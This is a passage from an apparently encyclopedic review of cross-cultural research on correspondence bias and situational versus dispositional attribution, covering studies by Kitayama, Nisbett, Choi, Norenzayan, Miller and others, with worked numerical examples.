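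FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the project as the only replication of Miyamoto and Kitayama's study and marks it as successful. The project replicated the bias, but in its comparison Klein's team did not find the cultural difference, which was the reason for the original study.

### Inferring first and correcting later

Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988), in *On Cognitive Busyness*, proposed what psychologists usually call the two-stage model, which could explain why East Asian readers show the bias in some versions of the experiment and not in others. An observer who has recognised what someone is doing first infers a matching trait, quickly and with almost no effort. The observer then corrects that inference for the situation, which takes attention.

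To test it, they showed people silent clips of a woman talking to a stranger. In most of the clips she looked anxious. Some viewers were told that she was discussing embarrassing topics, such as her sexual fantasies, and others that she was discussing harmless topics, such as travel. The embarrassing topics would make almost anyone anxious, so they were enough to explain her behaviour. Viewers who only watched the clips allowed for this, and rated her as a less anxious person when the topics were embarrassing. Other viewers had to memorise the list of topics while they watched. They rated her much the same whichever list they had, even though they were rehearsing the information that should have changed their ratings.

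In a second experiment, participants listened to a speech arguing a side the speaker had been assigned. Those who expected to write a speech of their own afterwards corrected less for the assignment than those who did not. As with the memory task, the distraction interfered with the correction but not with the first inference.

Some simple arithmetic shows why the model matters for comparing cultures. Suppose the quick inference produces a first gap between the two writers, and correction then removes a fraction c of it:

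final gap = first gap × (1 − c)

In Miyamoto and Kitayama's study, the final gap for the unrevealing essay was about 7.5 points for Americans and 2.25 for Japanese. If both groups began with a gap of 9, the Americans removed a sixth of it and the Japanese three quarters. But the final gaps would be the same if both groups removed a sixth, with the Americans starting at 9 and the Japanese at only 2.7. One therefore cannot tell from the final ratings alone whether a group corrects more or infers less in the first place. Distraction can help because it brings the correction, c, close to zero, which leaves the final gap close to the initial one.

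The model also offers a possible explanation for the result of Choi and Nisbett's second experiment. If Koreans made the same quick inference as Americans, writing an assigned essay could have reminded them of the constraint just when they were ready to correct for it. Choi, Nisbett and Ara Norenzayan similarly argued in a 1999 review that thinking in terms of dispositions is common across cultures, and that East Asians differ mainly in giving more weight to the context as well.

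### Which step differs

Researchers who have tried to separate the two steps have reached three different conclusions. The table shows what each predicts about how East Asians and Americans will differ.

| If East Asians… | Bias with full attention | Bias when distracted | Quick association of a trait with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| make the same quick inference and put more effort into correcting it | weaker | as strong | present |
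| make the same quick inference and correct it without effort | weaker | still weaker | present |
| seldom make the quick inference | weaker | still weaker | weak or absent |

Matthew Lieberman, Johanna Jarcho and Junko Obayashi (2005) found evidence that the cultural difference arises when people make an effort to correct their automatic attributions. American and East Asian participants made similar attributions when a second task occupied their attention, but different ones when they had attention to spare.

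Eric Knowles and colleagues (2001) gave participants in the United States and Hong Kong an attitude-attribution task, with and without a distracting second task. Distraction increased the Americans' bias, as the two-stage model predicts, but it did not increase the bias of the Hong Kong participants. The researchers concluded that East Asians correct for the situation automatically. A lifetime of practice in allowing for circumstances could plausibly have this effect.

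However, their result does not show that any correction took place. Distraction would also have no effect on people who never made the quick inference, since they would have nothing to correct. The two possibilities differ in the last column of the table, and testing that difference requires a task that detects an inference before participants are asked to judge.

Jinkyung Na and Kitayama (2011) used such a task in *Spontaneous Trait Inference Is Culture-Specific*. European American and Asian American participants memorised faces paired with behaviour, for what they thought was a memory test. Live Science's *Culture Influences Judgment of Others* gives the example of Julie, who checks the fire alarm every night. Participants later saw each face again, followed by a string of letters, and had to decide as fast as possible whether the letters made a word. Nobody asked them what Julie was like,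 but if they had already decided she was cautious, seeing her face should have made the word "cautious" easier to recognise.

It did for the European Americans. A word meaning the opposite of the implied trait also produced a brain response in them that usually accompanies a word that does not fit its context. The Asian Americans showed neither effect. In Medical Xpress' *Actions and personality, east and west* (2011), Kitayama takes this to mean that deliberate effort is only part of the difference, and that "the immediate response to somebody's behavior appears to be very different".

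That argument has a gap, because Na and Kitayama's task measured two steps together. To recognise "cautious" faster on seeing Julie's face, a participant must have thought of the trait on reading about the alarm and also attached it to Julie. The Asian American participants may have thought of caution as readily as anyone and connected it with what Julie did, without storing it as a fact about her. That would still be a cultural difference in how people form impressions, but a different one from failing to think of the trait.

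Differences between individuals give some independent support to the idea that the inference is habitual. Kimberly Duff and Leonard Newman (1997) measured each participant's individualism instead of assuming it from nationality. People who scored higher were more likely to infer traits spontaneously and less likely to infer situational causes spontaneously. This result avoids the objection that two countries differ in many ways besides their values, but a correlation doesn't show whether individualism produces the habit.

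Some of the disagreement probably comes from the tasks. Julie is under no constraint, so inferring that she is cautious is not an error, and the result bears on correspondence bias only if people make the same quick inference when a constraint is present. The tasks also involve different inferences, one about an attitude towards capital punishment and the other about a personality trait. An assigned essay states an opinion outright, so a reader can hardly avoid thinking of the matching attitude, whereas checking an alarm suggests a trait only to someone inclined to look for one. East Asian readers could therefore infer attitudes as quickly as Americans do but infer traits less often. The participants also differed, and students in Hong Kong may have little in common with Asian Americans beyond the label that researchers give them.

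There is now much better evidence that the bias exists in collectivist populations than that these populations correct it more. Chinese, Korean and Japanese readers have all shown the bias in at least one version of the essay experiment, and it was significant in every sample that Klein's team tested, including those outside the West. The evidence for stronger correction comes mainly from the experiments of Choi and Nisbett and of Masuda and Kitayama. In both, a vivid constraint moved East Asian participants more than American ones. Klein's team did not include a condition that made the constraint vivid, so their results neither support nor contradict this finding. Repeating Choi and Nisbett's second experiment in many countries, with freely chosen essays for comparison and a distracting task for half of the readers, would test the correction claim directly and help to show which step differs.

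## Rating scales for everyday vignettes

The essay experiment measures what readers infer about a writer. To measure how people explain an act, psychologists often ask participants to read a short vignette about someone who did something good or bad, then rate how far they agree that the person's character, or the situation, caused it. The method is quick and doesn't require anyone to code the answers, but ratings depend on how people use the scale as well as on what they think of the act. Researchers have since given such vignettes to language models.

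### Four statements about each act

Shinobu Kitayama and colleagues used one version of the scale in 2006 to compare regions of Japan, and again when Kitayama, Park and colleagues (2009), in *A Cultural Task Analysis of Implicit Independence*, compared four countries. It has four vignettes. Two are about admirable acts, such as a baseball player who holds free baseball camps during his vacation. The other two are about bad ones, such as a surgeon who covers up a major medical mistake. After each vignette, participants rate four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). For the surgeon, they amount to these:

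| | About the person | About the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | The surgeon's character, attitude or temperament influenced the act | The atmosphere, social norms or other surroundings influenced the act |
| What if? | With a different character, the surgeon would have acted differently | In different surroundings, the surgeon would have acted differently |

Participants can answer the two rows differently. They might agree that the surgeon's timidity played a part and still think that a bolder surgeon at the same hospital would have kept quiet too. They can also agree with all four statements, because they don't have to choose between the person and the situation.

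### Calculating the attribution index

On this scale, a reader who rates the surgeon's character 6 and 5 and the surroundings 4 and 5 has an attribution index of 5.5 − 4.5 = 1.0.

Now suppose that one group answers in English and another in Chinese, with these averages:

| | Disposition | Situation | Attribution index | Mean of all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English answers | 5.2 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
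| Chinese answers | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 4.9 |
| Difference | −0.2 | +0.4 | −0.6 | +0.1 |

The index is 0.6 lower in Chinese, a large difference on a seven-point scale. A researcher who averaged all the statements together would see a difference of only 0.1 and might conclude that the two groups explain behaviour alike. The dispositional and situational differences run in opposite directions, so they nearly cancel in the pooled average, which mostly measures how readily people agree with statements. If the dispositional mean had been 0.3 lower and the situational mean 0.3 higher, the pooled average would not have changed, but the index would still have been 0.6 lower.

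The higher situational ratings account for two thirds of the fall in the index, which readers can see only when the two means are shown side by side.

### Japanese, American and European students

The 2009 participants were white students at universities in Michigan, Essex and Hamburg, and Japanese students in Kyoto and Tokyo. Each group answered in its own language. The table gives each group's mean index divided by the standard deviation of its members' indexes, calculated from the published t-tests. It also gives each group's difference from the Japanese group as Cohen's d.

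| Students | Number | Mean index, in standard deviations | Difference from Japanese students (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 94 | 1.17 | 0.70 |
| British | 91 | 1.38 | 0.79 |
| German | 123 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| Japanese | 114 | 0.45 | |

All four groups rated disposition above situation. The Japanese students did so less strongly, but their index was still well above zero, as was that of Lien and colleagues' Taiwanese students when the killer was a student. The groups also overlap a good deal. If the indexes follow a bell curve, a d of 0.70 means that in a randomly picked pair of one American and one Japanese student, the American would have the higher index about 69 per cent of the time.

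Kitayama and colleagues expected the Americans to be more dispositional than the Europeans, but no difference among the three Western groups exceeded a d of 0.16. On the study's four other measures, the Americans were generally more "independent", the paper's term for tending to see oneself as separate from others and to act on one's own goals. One of these measures was how much larger a circle people drew for themselves than for their friends. Kitayama and colleagues suggest that the vignettes draw on ideas common to all Western societies, and that stories about adventure or business risk might reveal a difference between Americans and Europeans. They had not tested this.

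The earlier study compared Japanese people from the mainland with those from Hokkaido, the country's northernmost island and once a frontier for mainland settlers. According to the University of Michigan's *‘Cowboy’ culture can be seen in some Japanese*, the 682 participants were Americans, students born in Hokkaido, students who had moved there from the mainland, and mainland students. Those born in Hokkaido were as likely as the Americans to rate disposition above situation. Students who had moved there showed this tendency less strongly, at about the same level as students in Kyoto, so a few years on the island do not seem to be enough to produce it.

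All the Japanese groups shared a nationality and a language, so neither can explain the difference between the groups. In the four-country study, by contrast, the Japanese participants differed from everyone else in both nationality and language. The Hokkaido result also means that a comparison of Japan with the United States can depend on which Japanese students take part.

A later test in Sapporo, Hokkaido, raises doubts about the original vignettes. About 100 ordinary residents rated them along with two rewritten sets. With the original set, people who agreed more with the dispositional statements also agreed more with the situational ones, and people with higher IQ scores agreed more with both. Neither pattern appeared with the rewritten sets. The link with IQ may have arisen because some residents found the "what if" statements hard to follow and gave cautious ratings.

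Kitayama's team had checked that the four statements fell into a dispositional pair and a situational pair in every country. They used factor analysis, which groups ratings that rise and fall together. But they chose the varimax form, which keeps the groups uncorrelated by construction, so it would not have revealed this problem.

The wording also changed how the Sapporo residents compared with the students in the 2006 study. Their index was small on the original vignettes, like that of the mainland students, but larger than that of the American students on both rewritten sets. The original wording may have caused part of the gap between Japan and the United States. Alternatively, people in Hokkaido may be as dispositional as Americans, and the better vignettes detected it. Researchers would have to give the rewritten vignettes to Americans and mainland Japanese as well to decide between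 these explanations.

### Korean and American ratings and predictions

If East Asians have a lower index than Americans, they may give less weight to character, more weight to circumstances, or both. Norenzayan, Choi and Nisbett (2002) tried to separate these possibilities in *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Inference*. Twice, with different students each time, they asked Koreans and Americans to rate three general arguments about behaviour from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree).

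| Argument | Americans, first sample | Koreans, first sample | Americans, second sample | Koreans, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality mostly determines behaviour | 5.00 | 5.19 | 4.59 | 4.82 |
| The situation mostly determines behaviour | 5.43 | 5.91 | 4.67 | 5.27 |
| The two always determine it jointly | 7.95 | 7.79 | 7.32 | 7.99 |
| Personality rating minus situation rating | −0.43 | −0.72 | −0.08 | −0.45 |

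The Koreans agreed more than the Americans with the argument for the situation in both samples. The two groups did not differ reliably on the argument for personality, and the Koreans' averages were if anything slightly higher. So the Koreans' lower index comes from giving circumstances more weight, and there is no sign that they gave character less. In the first sample, the ratings of these two arguments were almost unrelated within each country (correlations of 0.05 and 0.15), which means that people who believed strongly in personality did not reject situational explanations. Both groups liked the third argument best, but it is not included in the attribution index.

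Even the Americans have a negative index here, although American students had a strongly positive one on Kitayama's vignettes. This is probably because the argument for personality was worded in extreme terms, with personality guiding people "no matter what circumstances the person is in". An index of zero is therefore not a neutral point, for the same reason that a middling score on the Castro scale was not. But the indexes of two groups can be compared on the same items.

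Norenzayan and colleagues also asked students to predict behaviour. In one item, person A volunteers more hours than person B at a blood drive. The students estimated the chance that A would also give more money than B to a homeless person, on a scale from 50 per cent (no idea) to 100 per cent. On items like this one, about particular acts, Americans averaged 71.5 per cent and Koreans 72.7 per cent. Koreans and Americans expected about the same consistency in people's behaviour when they were told nothing about the circumstances.

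Another experiment added information about the circumstances. In one story, Jim gives a stranger a quarter for a phone call. On another day, a teenager asks him for a dollar for the bus. In one version Jim has several dollars, and in the other he has only one, and giving it away would make him miss his own bus and an important meeting. Participants estimated from 0 to 100 how likely Jim was to help. Participants of both nationalities took the circumstances into account. Across six such stories, the average estimate was 78 when the situation made the act easy and 30 when the situation made it hard.

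Half of the participants had first estimated how many people out of 100 would help in that situation. This made the Koreans' predictions about Jim depend more on his circumstances, but had no effect on the Americans' predictions. Choi and Nisbett's essay experiment found the same pattern, in which writing an assigned essay changed the Koreans' judgements but not the Americans'. But the vignette experiment had only 58 participants, about seven in each of eight conditions, so it is weak evidence by itself.

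If the pattern is real, a vignette about a surgeon may show a clear cultural difference when it dwells on the hospital's fear of lawsuits, but none when it barely mentions the surgeon's circumstances. A study with only a few vignettes could therefore find either result, depending on how much situational detail they happen to include.

"Character" may also mean different things to different readers. Koreans disagreed more than Americans with statements that people cannot change their personality (3.87 versus 3.27 on a six-point scale). A Korean and an American might therefore both rate the surgeon's character at 6 as a cause of the cover-up, but disagree about whether the surgeon would do it again.

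### Agreeing with everything and staying near the middle

Avoiding the ends of the scale can distort these ratings, as it can in the essay experiment, and so can a habit of agreeing with every statement. A simple model shows how. Suppose that someone's true opinion on the seven-point scale is r, but the rating they give is

rating = 4 + k × (r − 4) + a

Here a is the amount that a habit of agreeing adds to every rating, and k is a number below 1 for people who stay near the midpoint of 4. The index is the difference between two ratings, so a cancels out, but k multiplies the whole index. If k is one half, a true index of 0.8 is measured as 0.4.

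Comparing both means helps to check whether a group simply prefers the midpoint. If the Chinese group in the earlier example had the same opinions as the English group but a stronger preference for the midpoint, both of its means should be closer to 4. Its situational mean is further from 4, at 4.8 compared with 4.4 for the English group, so a preference for the midpoint cannot be the whole explanation.

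A mixture of the two habits could explain the ratings. With k at 0.25 and a at 0.7, opinions of 5.2 and 4.4 become ratings of 5.0 and 4.8. That would take a very strong preference for the midpoint, but two means can never rule out a mixture, because some pair of values always fits. Ruling it out requires other items, such as one vignette about an act that almost anyone would attribute to character, like unprompted cruelty, and another about an act that almost anyone would attribute to circumstances. The ratings of those two vignettes show how much of the scale each group uses.

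Statements worded in the opposite direction also help, because agreeing with everything then raises the score on some items and lowers it on others. In Kitayama's version, agreement always means that a cause mattered, so a habit of agreeing could account for some of the link between the two kinds of rating in Sapporo. However, Norenzayan's Korean participants were less willing than the Americans to agree that personality is fixed, when a general habit of agreeing would have made them more willing.

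### From countries to individuals

Kitayama and colleagues found that a person's attribution index does not work as a measure of how collectivist that person is. Americans and Japanese differed in the expected direction on both the vignettes (d = 0.70) and a test of attention to a line inside a frame (d = 0.67). But the correlation between the two measures was −0.03 among the Americans and 0.00 among the Japanese. The average correlation across all of the study's measures and countries was 0.01.

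These findings are compatible. If a sample is half American and half Japanese, two differences of that size produce a correlation of about 0.1 across the whole sample, even when there is no correlation within either country. A student's tendency to explain behaviour by circumstances is then a slight clue to nationality, but once the nationality is known, it doesn't help predict how that student looks at a line in a frame.

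Jinkyung Na and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2010 with a much larger set of tests. They used ten measures of social orientation, which is how far people see themselves as bound up with others, and ten of analytic and holistic thinking. Analytic thinking concentrates on an object and its properties, while holistic thinking takes in the whole field around it. Their co-author Gonzalez (2011) reports in *If you find a correlation at the cultural level* that the measures separated the groups, but the correlations among the social measures were negligible and the cognitive measures did not form a consistent pattern across individuals.

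Unreliable tests could produce the missing correlations, since two noisy measures will hardly correlate. But 41 Chinese students who took the tasks from the four-country study twice, about three weeks apart, gave fairly stable answers on nearly all of them. Kitayama's team explain the missing correlations by saying that people live up to their culture's ideals in different ways. For example, one American may pursue independence by being unusual and another by being ambitious, and they develop different mental habits as a result. The results fit this explanation, but they fit equally well with the view that "independence" is not a single trait and that countries differ in attention and attribution for unrelated reasons. The team acknowledge that they had not fully expected the zero correlations, so these are weak support for a theory that explains them afterwards.

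People's descriptions of themselves are no better guide. On a standard questionnaire in Kitayama's four-country study, the Americans described themselves as the most interdependent and the Japanese as the least. Similarly, in *Differences in eye movements for face recognition between Canadian and Chinese participants* (2023), the Chinese participants rated themselves as more individualist than the Canadians did, mostly because of their answers about competition. Within each of the four countries in Kitayama's study, self-descriptions were almost unrelated to the vignette ratings. Individualism scores did predict trait inferences in Duff and Newman's work, but those inferences were spontaneous, while the vignettes call for deliberate judgements.

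Attribution also varies by social class within a country. Magid, Sarkol and Mesoudi (2017), in *Experimental priming of independent and interdependent activity*, cite earlier research in which people of higher socio-economic status gave more dispositional explanations, in both Western and non-Western countries. Na's team likewise treated both social classes and countries as groups that differ in social orientation and thinking style.

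Samples that differ in social class can make two countries appear to differ when they don't. Suppose two countries are identical, and in both the index is 0.4 higher among middle-class people than among working-class people. If one sample is 80 per cent middle-class and the other 40 per cent, the first sample's index will be 0.16 higher. Comparing only students reduces this problem, but does not remove it if university is open to most people in one country and only to a small elite in the other. Results from students also may not hold for other people in their country, as the Sapporo residents' low scores on the original vignettes suggest.

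### Samples beyond East Asia

Most of this research compares East Asians with Americans and describes the result as a difference between collectivists and individualists. That generalization is justified only if collectivist populations outside East Asia explain behaviour as East Asians do.

The widest evidence for it concerns contextualism, the belief that one can understand individuals by knowing their context, which is close to situational attribution. Smith and Bond (2019), in *Cultures and Persons*, review research on this belief. In data from adults in 35 nations, contextualism was higher where people's values were more collectivist. This suggests that the link between collectivism and attention to circumstances is not peculiar to East Asia. But the correlation is between countries and, given Na's results, is little evidence about individuals. Agreeing that context matters in general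 is also different from explaining a particular act by it. Researchers had checked that the scale's six items relate to one another in the same way in each country, but that check does not detect a habit of agreeing with statements, which would raise a country's average without changing how the items relate.

Other research suggests that populations labeled collectivist differ from one another. According to *Compassion in Mexico and the United States* (2025), people in Latin America value close ties to family and community but, unlike people in East Asia, also value showing their emotions. Some psychologists call this a different kind of interdependence. Others think Latin American societies are collectivist but encourage people to see themselves as independent, which would mean that collectivism can exist without the interdependent view of the self that the usual definition includes.

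Cultural psychologists have begun to sort these varieties by region. They propose that people maintain their ties by avoiding conflict in much of East Asia, by asserting themselves to protect their own group in Arab societies, by expressing emotions that others can share in Latin America, and by arguing disagreements out in South Asia. These four approaches may not all lead to situational explanations. Someone who avoids conflict has a reason to look for the pressures behind a neighbour's rudeness, but someone whose standing depends on answering an insult may have more reason to consider the character of the person who gave it. The Hindu adults in Miller's study favoured situational explanations, which suggests that approaches other than avoiding conflict can also lead to them.

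*Are Mediterranean Societies “Cultures of Honor?”* (2024) allows for a pattern based on honour that is neither Western nor East Asian. Participants in three world regions completed eight tasks, which gave ten separate scores for social orientation and thinking style. Keeping the scores separate seems wise. A population may be independent in its emotions and interdependent in its loyalties, and averaging the two would place it halfway between the United States and Japan, as if it were a weaker version of both.

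A single country can also contain more than one pattern. *Historical Sustenance Style and Social Orientations in China* (2020) found Chinese Mongolians more independent than Han Chinese, the country's majority. Outside East Asia, Magid and colleagues give the example of Russians, who are more interdependent and think more holistically than Americans. These comparisons are about social orientation and thinking style in general. Such measures correlate only weakly with one another, so it is risky to assume that attribution differs in the same way. In Kitayama's study, for example, Americans and Europeans differed on most measures of independence but had practically the same attribution index.

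## Why cultures might differ, and whether the tendency is an error

Psychologists have traced the cultural difference in attribution to how people see themselves, what they habitually pay attention to, and how much power they think situations have. These explanations overlap, but some of their predictions differ, so evidence can support one over another. None of them settles whether people are mistaken when they favour character over situation in explaining behaviour. That depends on how much an act reveals about the person.

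### Independent and interdependent selves

Markus and Kitayama (1991), in *Culture and the Self*, gave the most influential explanation. People with an independent self think of themselves as separate from others and believe that their own traits, abilities and motives guide what they do. People with an interdependent self think of themselves as part of their relationships and expect their behaviour to depend on the people around them. They believe they have traits too, but see those traits as tied to particular situations and a poor guide to behaviour. Markus and Kitayama associate the independent self with the United States and much of western Europe, and the interdependent self with Japan and other Asian cultures, as well as African, Latin American and many southern European ones.

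People who think this way about themselves probably think of others the same way. When Richard Shweder and Edmund Bourne asked people to describe close acquaintances, 46 per cent of the Americans' descriptions made no reference to context, compared with 20 per cent of the Indians'. Where an American might call a man selfish, an Indian might say that he hesitates to give his money away. Indians of every social class and level of education described people this way, so a lack of practice in abstract description probably doesn't explain the difference.

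Interdependent people also use trait words to describe themselves. Steven Cousins asked American and Japanese students to answer the question "Who am I?" twenty times. The Americans named more traits, such as being optimistic, while the Japanese more often named activities and roles. When Cousins then asked for descriptions of "me at home", "me with friends" and "me at school", the Japanese used more trait words than the Americans, who began to add qualifications, such as being "sometimes lazy at home". The Japanese students seem to have been willing to generalise once they knew which situation was meant. A vignette usually supplies a situation, so it may produce a smaller cultural difference than an open question about what someone is like.

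Markus and Kitayama also describe a second part of Joan Miller's study, in which Americans and Indians explained the same event instead of acts from their own lives. A motorcycle's back wheel burst and the passenger struck his head on the pavement. The driver, an attorney on his way to court, left him at a hospital without consulting the doctor, and the passenger died. Among the Americans' explanations, 36 per cent referred to the driver's dispositions and 17 per cent to the context, such as his duty to be in court. Among the Indians' explanations, 15 per cent referred to dispositions and 32 per cent to context. But the accident happened in India, so the Indian respondents may have known more about what a court there expects of an attorney.

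A duty belongs to the driver, but he has it only because of his relations with other people. Markus and Kitayama therefore doubted that the Indians' explanations were examples of the fundamental attribution error, and suggested that only people with independent selves might make it. Later essay experiments are evidence against this, because Chinese, Korean and Japanese readers have all shown correspondence bias. The theory's weaker claim, that interdependent people more often explain behaviour by roles and relationships, is still plausible.

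The theory also seems to imply that interdependent people will be more lenient towards offenders, since they see more of the pressures behind a crime. Park, Vepachedu and colleagues (2025), in *Not That Important Why You Did It*, note that studies across cultures contradict this. They propose that interdependent people give less weight to the cause of an act when they judge blame and punishment. Measuring blame is therefore a poor substitute for measuring attribution.

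### Analytic and holistic thinking

*Culture and Systems of Thought* (Nisbett, Peng and colleagues, 2001) explains the difference by general styles of thinking. Analytic thinkers consider an object apart from its context, categorize it by its attributes, and use rules about the category to explain what it does. Holistic thinkers attend to the whole context and explain events by the object's relationships with its surroundings. Nisbett and colleagues trace the analytic style to ancient Greece, where citizens debated in public, and the holistic style to ancient China, where people had to keep track of many obligations to one another. That history is speculative, but their claims about people today can be tested without it.

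One claim is that the difference extends well beyond judgements of people. Masuda and Nisbett showed Japanese and American participants animated underwater scenes. The two groups mentioned details of the main fish equally often, but the Japanese participants made about 70 per cent more statements about the background.

A general habit of looking at surroundings should also affect how people explain the movement of objects. The Chinese and American students in *Culture and Cause* explained the fish's movements differently but not the football's, which seems to count against the holistic account. However, Peng and Nisbett later found that Chinese participants referred to the surrounding field more than Americans did when explaining ambiguous physical events, such as ones that seemed to involve magnetism or flowing water. The two groups explained levers and colliding balls almost identically.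 A football that moves when something hits it is much like a colliding ball, and its cause may be too obvious for a habit of attention to matter. The football result therefore doesn't refute the holistic account but limits it to events that leave room for interpretation.

Holistic thinking can also make people more prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to believe that one knew the outcome all along. Choi and Nisbett told Koreans and Americans about a kind and religious student who was late to deliver a sermon and passed a man asking for help. In both countries, participants who were not told what the student did put the chance that he would help at about 80 per cent. Others were told that he had not helped, and estimated what they would have predicted without knowing this. The Americans still said about 80 per cent and were very surprised by the outcome, while the Koreans said about 50 per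 cent and were not very surprised. People who readily think of circumstances can explain almost anything, which may keep them from blaming character too quickly but may also make it harder for them to notice that an event was unexpected.

### A stronger belief in situations

In their 1999 review, Choi, Nisbett and Norenzayan attribute the difference mainly to East Asians' stronger belief that context is important. On this view, East Asians and Americans should give similar weight to character but different weight to circumstances, and the difference in correspondence bias should appear when situational constraints are hard to overlook.

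Norenzayan's Korean students fit the first prediction. They agreed with the argument for personality as much as the Americans did, and they agreed more with the argument for the situation. The Korean students who wrote an assigned essay themselves fit the second prediction. Miller's Indian adults gave a smaller share of dispositional reasons, but this may still be consistent with the view, because adding situational reasons lowers the share of dispositional ones even if their number stays the same. Na and Kitayama's experiment is harder to reconcile with it, because their Asian American participants did not appear to connect traits with faces spontaneously at all.

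This account fits the East Asian evidence better than the claim that interdependent people don't make the error. But it identifies what differs between the groups without explaining how the difference arose. Either an interdependent view of the self or a holistic style of thinking could have produced a stronger belief that situations shape behavior.

### Cultural images, and language as a cue

Comparisons between countries cannot isolate the effect of culture, because countries also differ in wealth, schooling and other ways. In 2000, Ying-yi Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by studying bicultural people, who have absorbed two cultures. They showed students in Hong Kong either American images, such as Superman, or Chinese ones, such as the Great Wall. The students then explained why one fish was swimming ahead of a group. Students who had seen Chinese images gave more weight to external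 causes, such as pressure from the other fish, than those shown American images.

All the students came from the same population, so differences in upbringing cannot easily explain the result. *How Cultures Move Through Minds*, a Stanford working paper, sets out the theory behind such experiments. A person can hold more than one system of cultural knowledge, and a piece of that knowledge guides interpretation only when it comes readily to mind. Psychologists call moving from one system to another "frame switching".

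The evidence for frame switching warrants some caution because other researchers have failed to reproduce several well-known findings in which a brief cue changed people's judgements. Magid and colleagues, for example, had participants work on a task alone or together and found no convincing effect on how they saw themselves or how they thought. The task did not use cultural images and may have been too weak a cue, so their result does not directly contradict Hong's.

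If an image of the Great Wall can bring Chinese ways of explaining behaviour to mind, the Chinese language might do so too. A bilingual student could then give a more situational answer in Chinese than in English without having changed any beliefs. In Kitayama's four-country study, each group answered in its own language, so some of the difference between Japanese and American students might come from the language of the questionnaire. Language is unlikely to explain all of the difference, because Nisbett and colleagues report similar differences whether East Asians worked in English or in their own languages.

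Language is a less clean cue than an image because translating a question also changes its wording. If the Chinese word for "character" suggests moral quality more strongly than the English word does, people may rate it differently just because of the translation. Researchers can separate the effect of the cultural cue from that of the wording by showing bilingual participants different images while keeping the language the same, and by having independent translators check the items. The same ambiguity arises when researchers give a language model a vignette in two languages.

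Biculturalism may also be more common than older studies assumed. *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* reports this finding in its title. If that finding holds, even participants from a single Chinese city may answer differently depending on what the questionnaire brings to mind.

### Whether individualism is the right explanation

All of these theories draw on the contrast between individualist and collectivist populations, but that contrast is less consistent than they suggest. *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism* (Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier, 2002) combined 83 studies of it. European Americans were more individualist and less collectivist than other groups overall, but they were no more individualist than African Americans or Latinos, and no less collectivist than Japanese or Koreans. Among the Asian groups, only the Chinese differed strongly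 from European Americans on both measures.

Oyserman and colleagues nevertheless found large cultural effects on attribution in a review of 170 studies. If collectivist values made people attend to situations, Koreans and Americans with similar values should explain behaviour alike. The reviewed studies cannot settle whether values explain the effects, because many never measured individualism. Researchers sometimes inferred it from earlier work (Oyserman and Lee, 2008).

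Takano and Osaka make a stronger objection about Japan. In *An Unsupported Common View*, they reviewed 15 studies comparing Japan with the United States, and 14 did not support the belief that the Japanese are more collectivist. They suggest that the belief may itself be a fundamental attribution error. Observers may have seen Japanese people act together under particular pressures and concluded that they had a collectivist character.

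A second review by Takano and Osaka in 2018 reached the same conclusion and drew four commentaries. Matsumoto (2018), in *Time to rethink the common view*, agreed with it and added that even Geert Hofstede's ranking of countries by individualism, the best known, puts Japan near the middle, at 40th of 83. Hamamura and Takemura (2018), in *Common view by whom?*, called the conclusion misguided and criticised the review's method. Takano and Osaka (2018) replied that all the commentaries shared their basic judgement that the common view is untenable, which is hard to reconcile with Hamamura and Takemura's criticism.

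People often defend the common view by arguing that respondents judge themselves against their neighbours. A Japanese woman who is more independent than her friends may give herself a high score for independence, even if she would seem interdependent in Chicago. Such comparisons would hide a real difference between countries. Matsumoto says that Takano and Osaka considered this possibility and argued convincingly that it does not change their main conclusion. Another defence is that a society can be collectivist in its laws, schools and newspapers even if its members do not score as collectivist on a questionnaire. Matsumoto accepts that this is possible but says the claim needs evidence from the institutions themselves.

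The objections weaken the collectivism explanation more than they weaken the findings. The Japanese students in Kitayama's study had a lower attribution index than the American students, whether or not Japan is collectivist. But if collectivism doesn't explain that difference, we have no reason to expect it in every country labeled collectivist.

### Reasons for intentional acts

Bertram Malle's objection concerns the attributions themselves. In 1999, he argued that people explain intentional and unintentional behaviour differently. They explain an unintentional event, such as tripping on a kerb, by its causes, which may lie in the person or the surroundings. They usually explain an intentional act by the person's reasons, the beliefs and desires that led the person to choose it.

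Suppose someone asks why Anna took an umbrella. One friend says, "It was going to rain," and another says, "She thought it was going to rain." Both give the same reason, because the weather could affect her choice only through her beliefs about it. But a researcher coding these answers might count the first as situational and the second as dispositional. Neither label fits, since rain does not force anyone to carry an umbrella, and a belief about one afternoon's weather is not a lasting trait.

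Malle accepts that people sometimes also explain where a reason came from. They might say that Anna always plans ahead or that her mother taught her to be careful. The division between person and situation makes more sense for these background explanations, but they are only one of the ways people explain a deliberate act.

The motorcycle accident shows how much this could matter. Under Miller's categories, the driver's pursuit of success counted as dispositional and his duty to be in court counted as contextual. Both can describe the same reason, that he wanted to do his job that day. If Americans tend to phrase such reasons as personal goals and Indians tend to phrase them as duties, the coding will show a cultural difference in attribution even where the two groups agree about why he left. The difference in phrasing may be interesting in its own right, but it is not evidence that either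 group overlooked the situation.

Researchers can answer much of this objection by counting lasting traits, reasons and outside pressures separately. Rating scales remove the need for a coder, but respondents who have a reason in mind must still decide whether to rate it as character or surroundings. The objection applies least to the essay experiment, because participants judge what the writer believes and don't have to explain anything, so that experiment is the best place to test whether people are mistaken.

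### How much an act should change an observer's mind

Suppose that a manager pressures her staff to exaggerate their sales figures, and that half of the staff are dishonest people. Under this pressure, 95 per cent of the dishonest employees exaggerate, and so do 80 per cent of the honest ones. An observer learns that one employee, chosen at random, did it. Bayes' rule gives the probability that this employee is dishonest:

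P(dishonest, given the act) = (0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

In a staff of 200, 95 dishonest and 80 honest employees would exaggerate, and 95 is 54 per cent of 175. An observer who sees an employee exaggerate should therefore raise the probability that the employee is dishonest from 0.50 to 0.54. An observer who raises it to 0.70 has inferred too much, but one who leaves it at 0.50 because the pressure explains everything has inferred slightly too little. So the group that makes the weakest dispositional inferences is not necessarily the most accurate.

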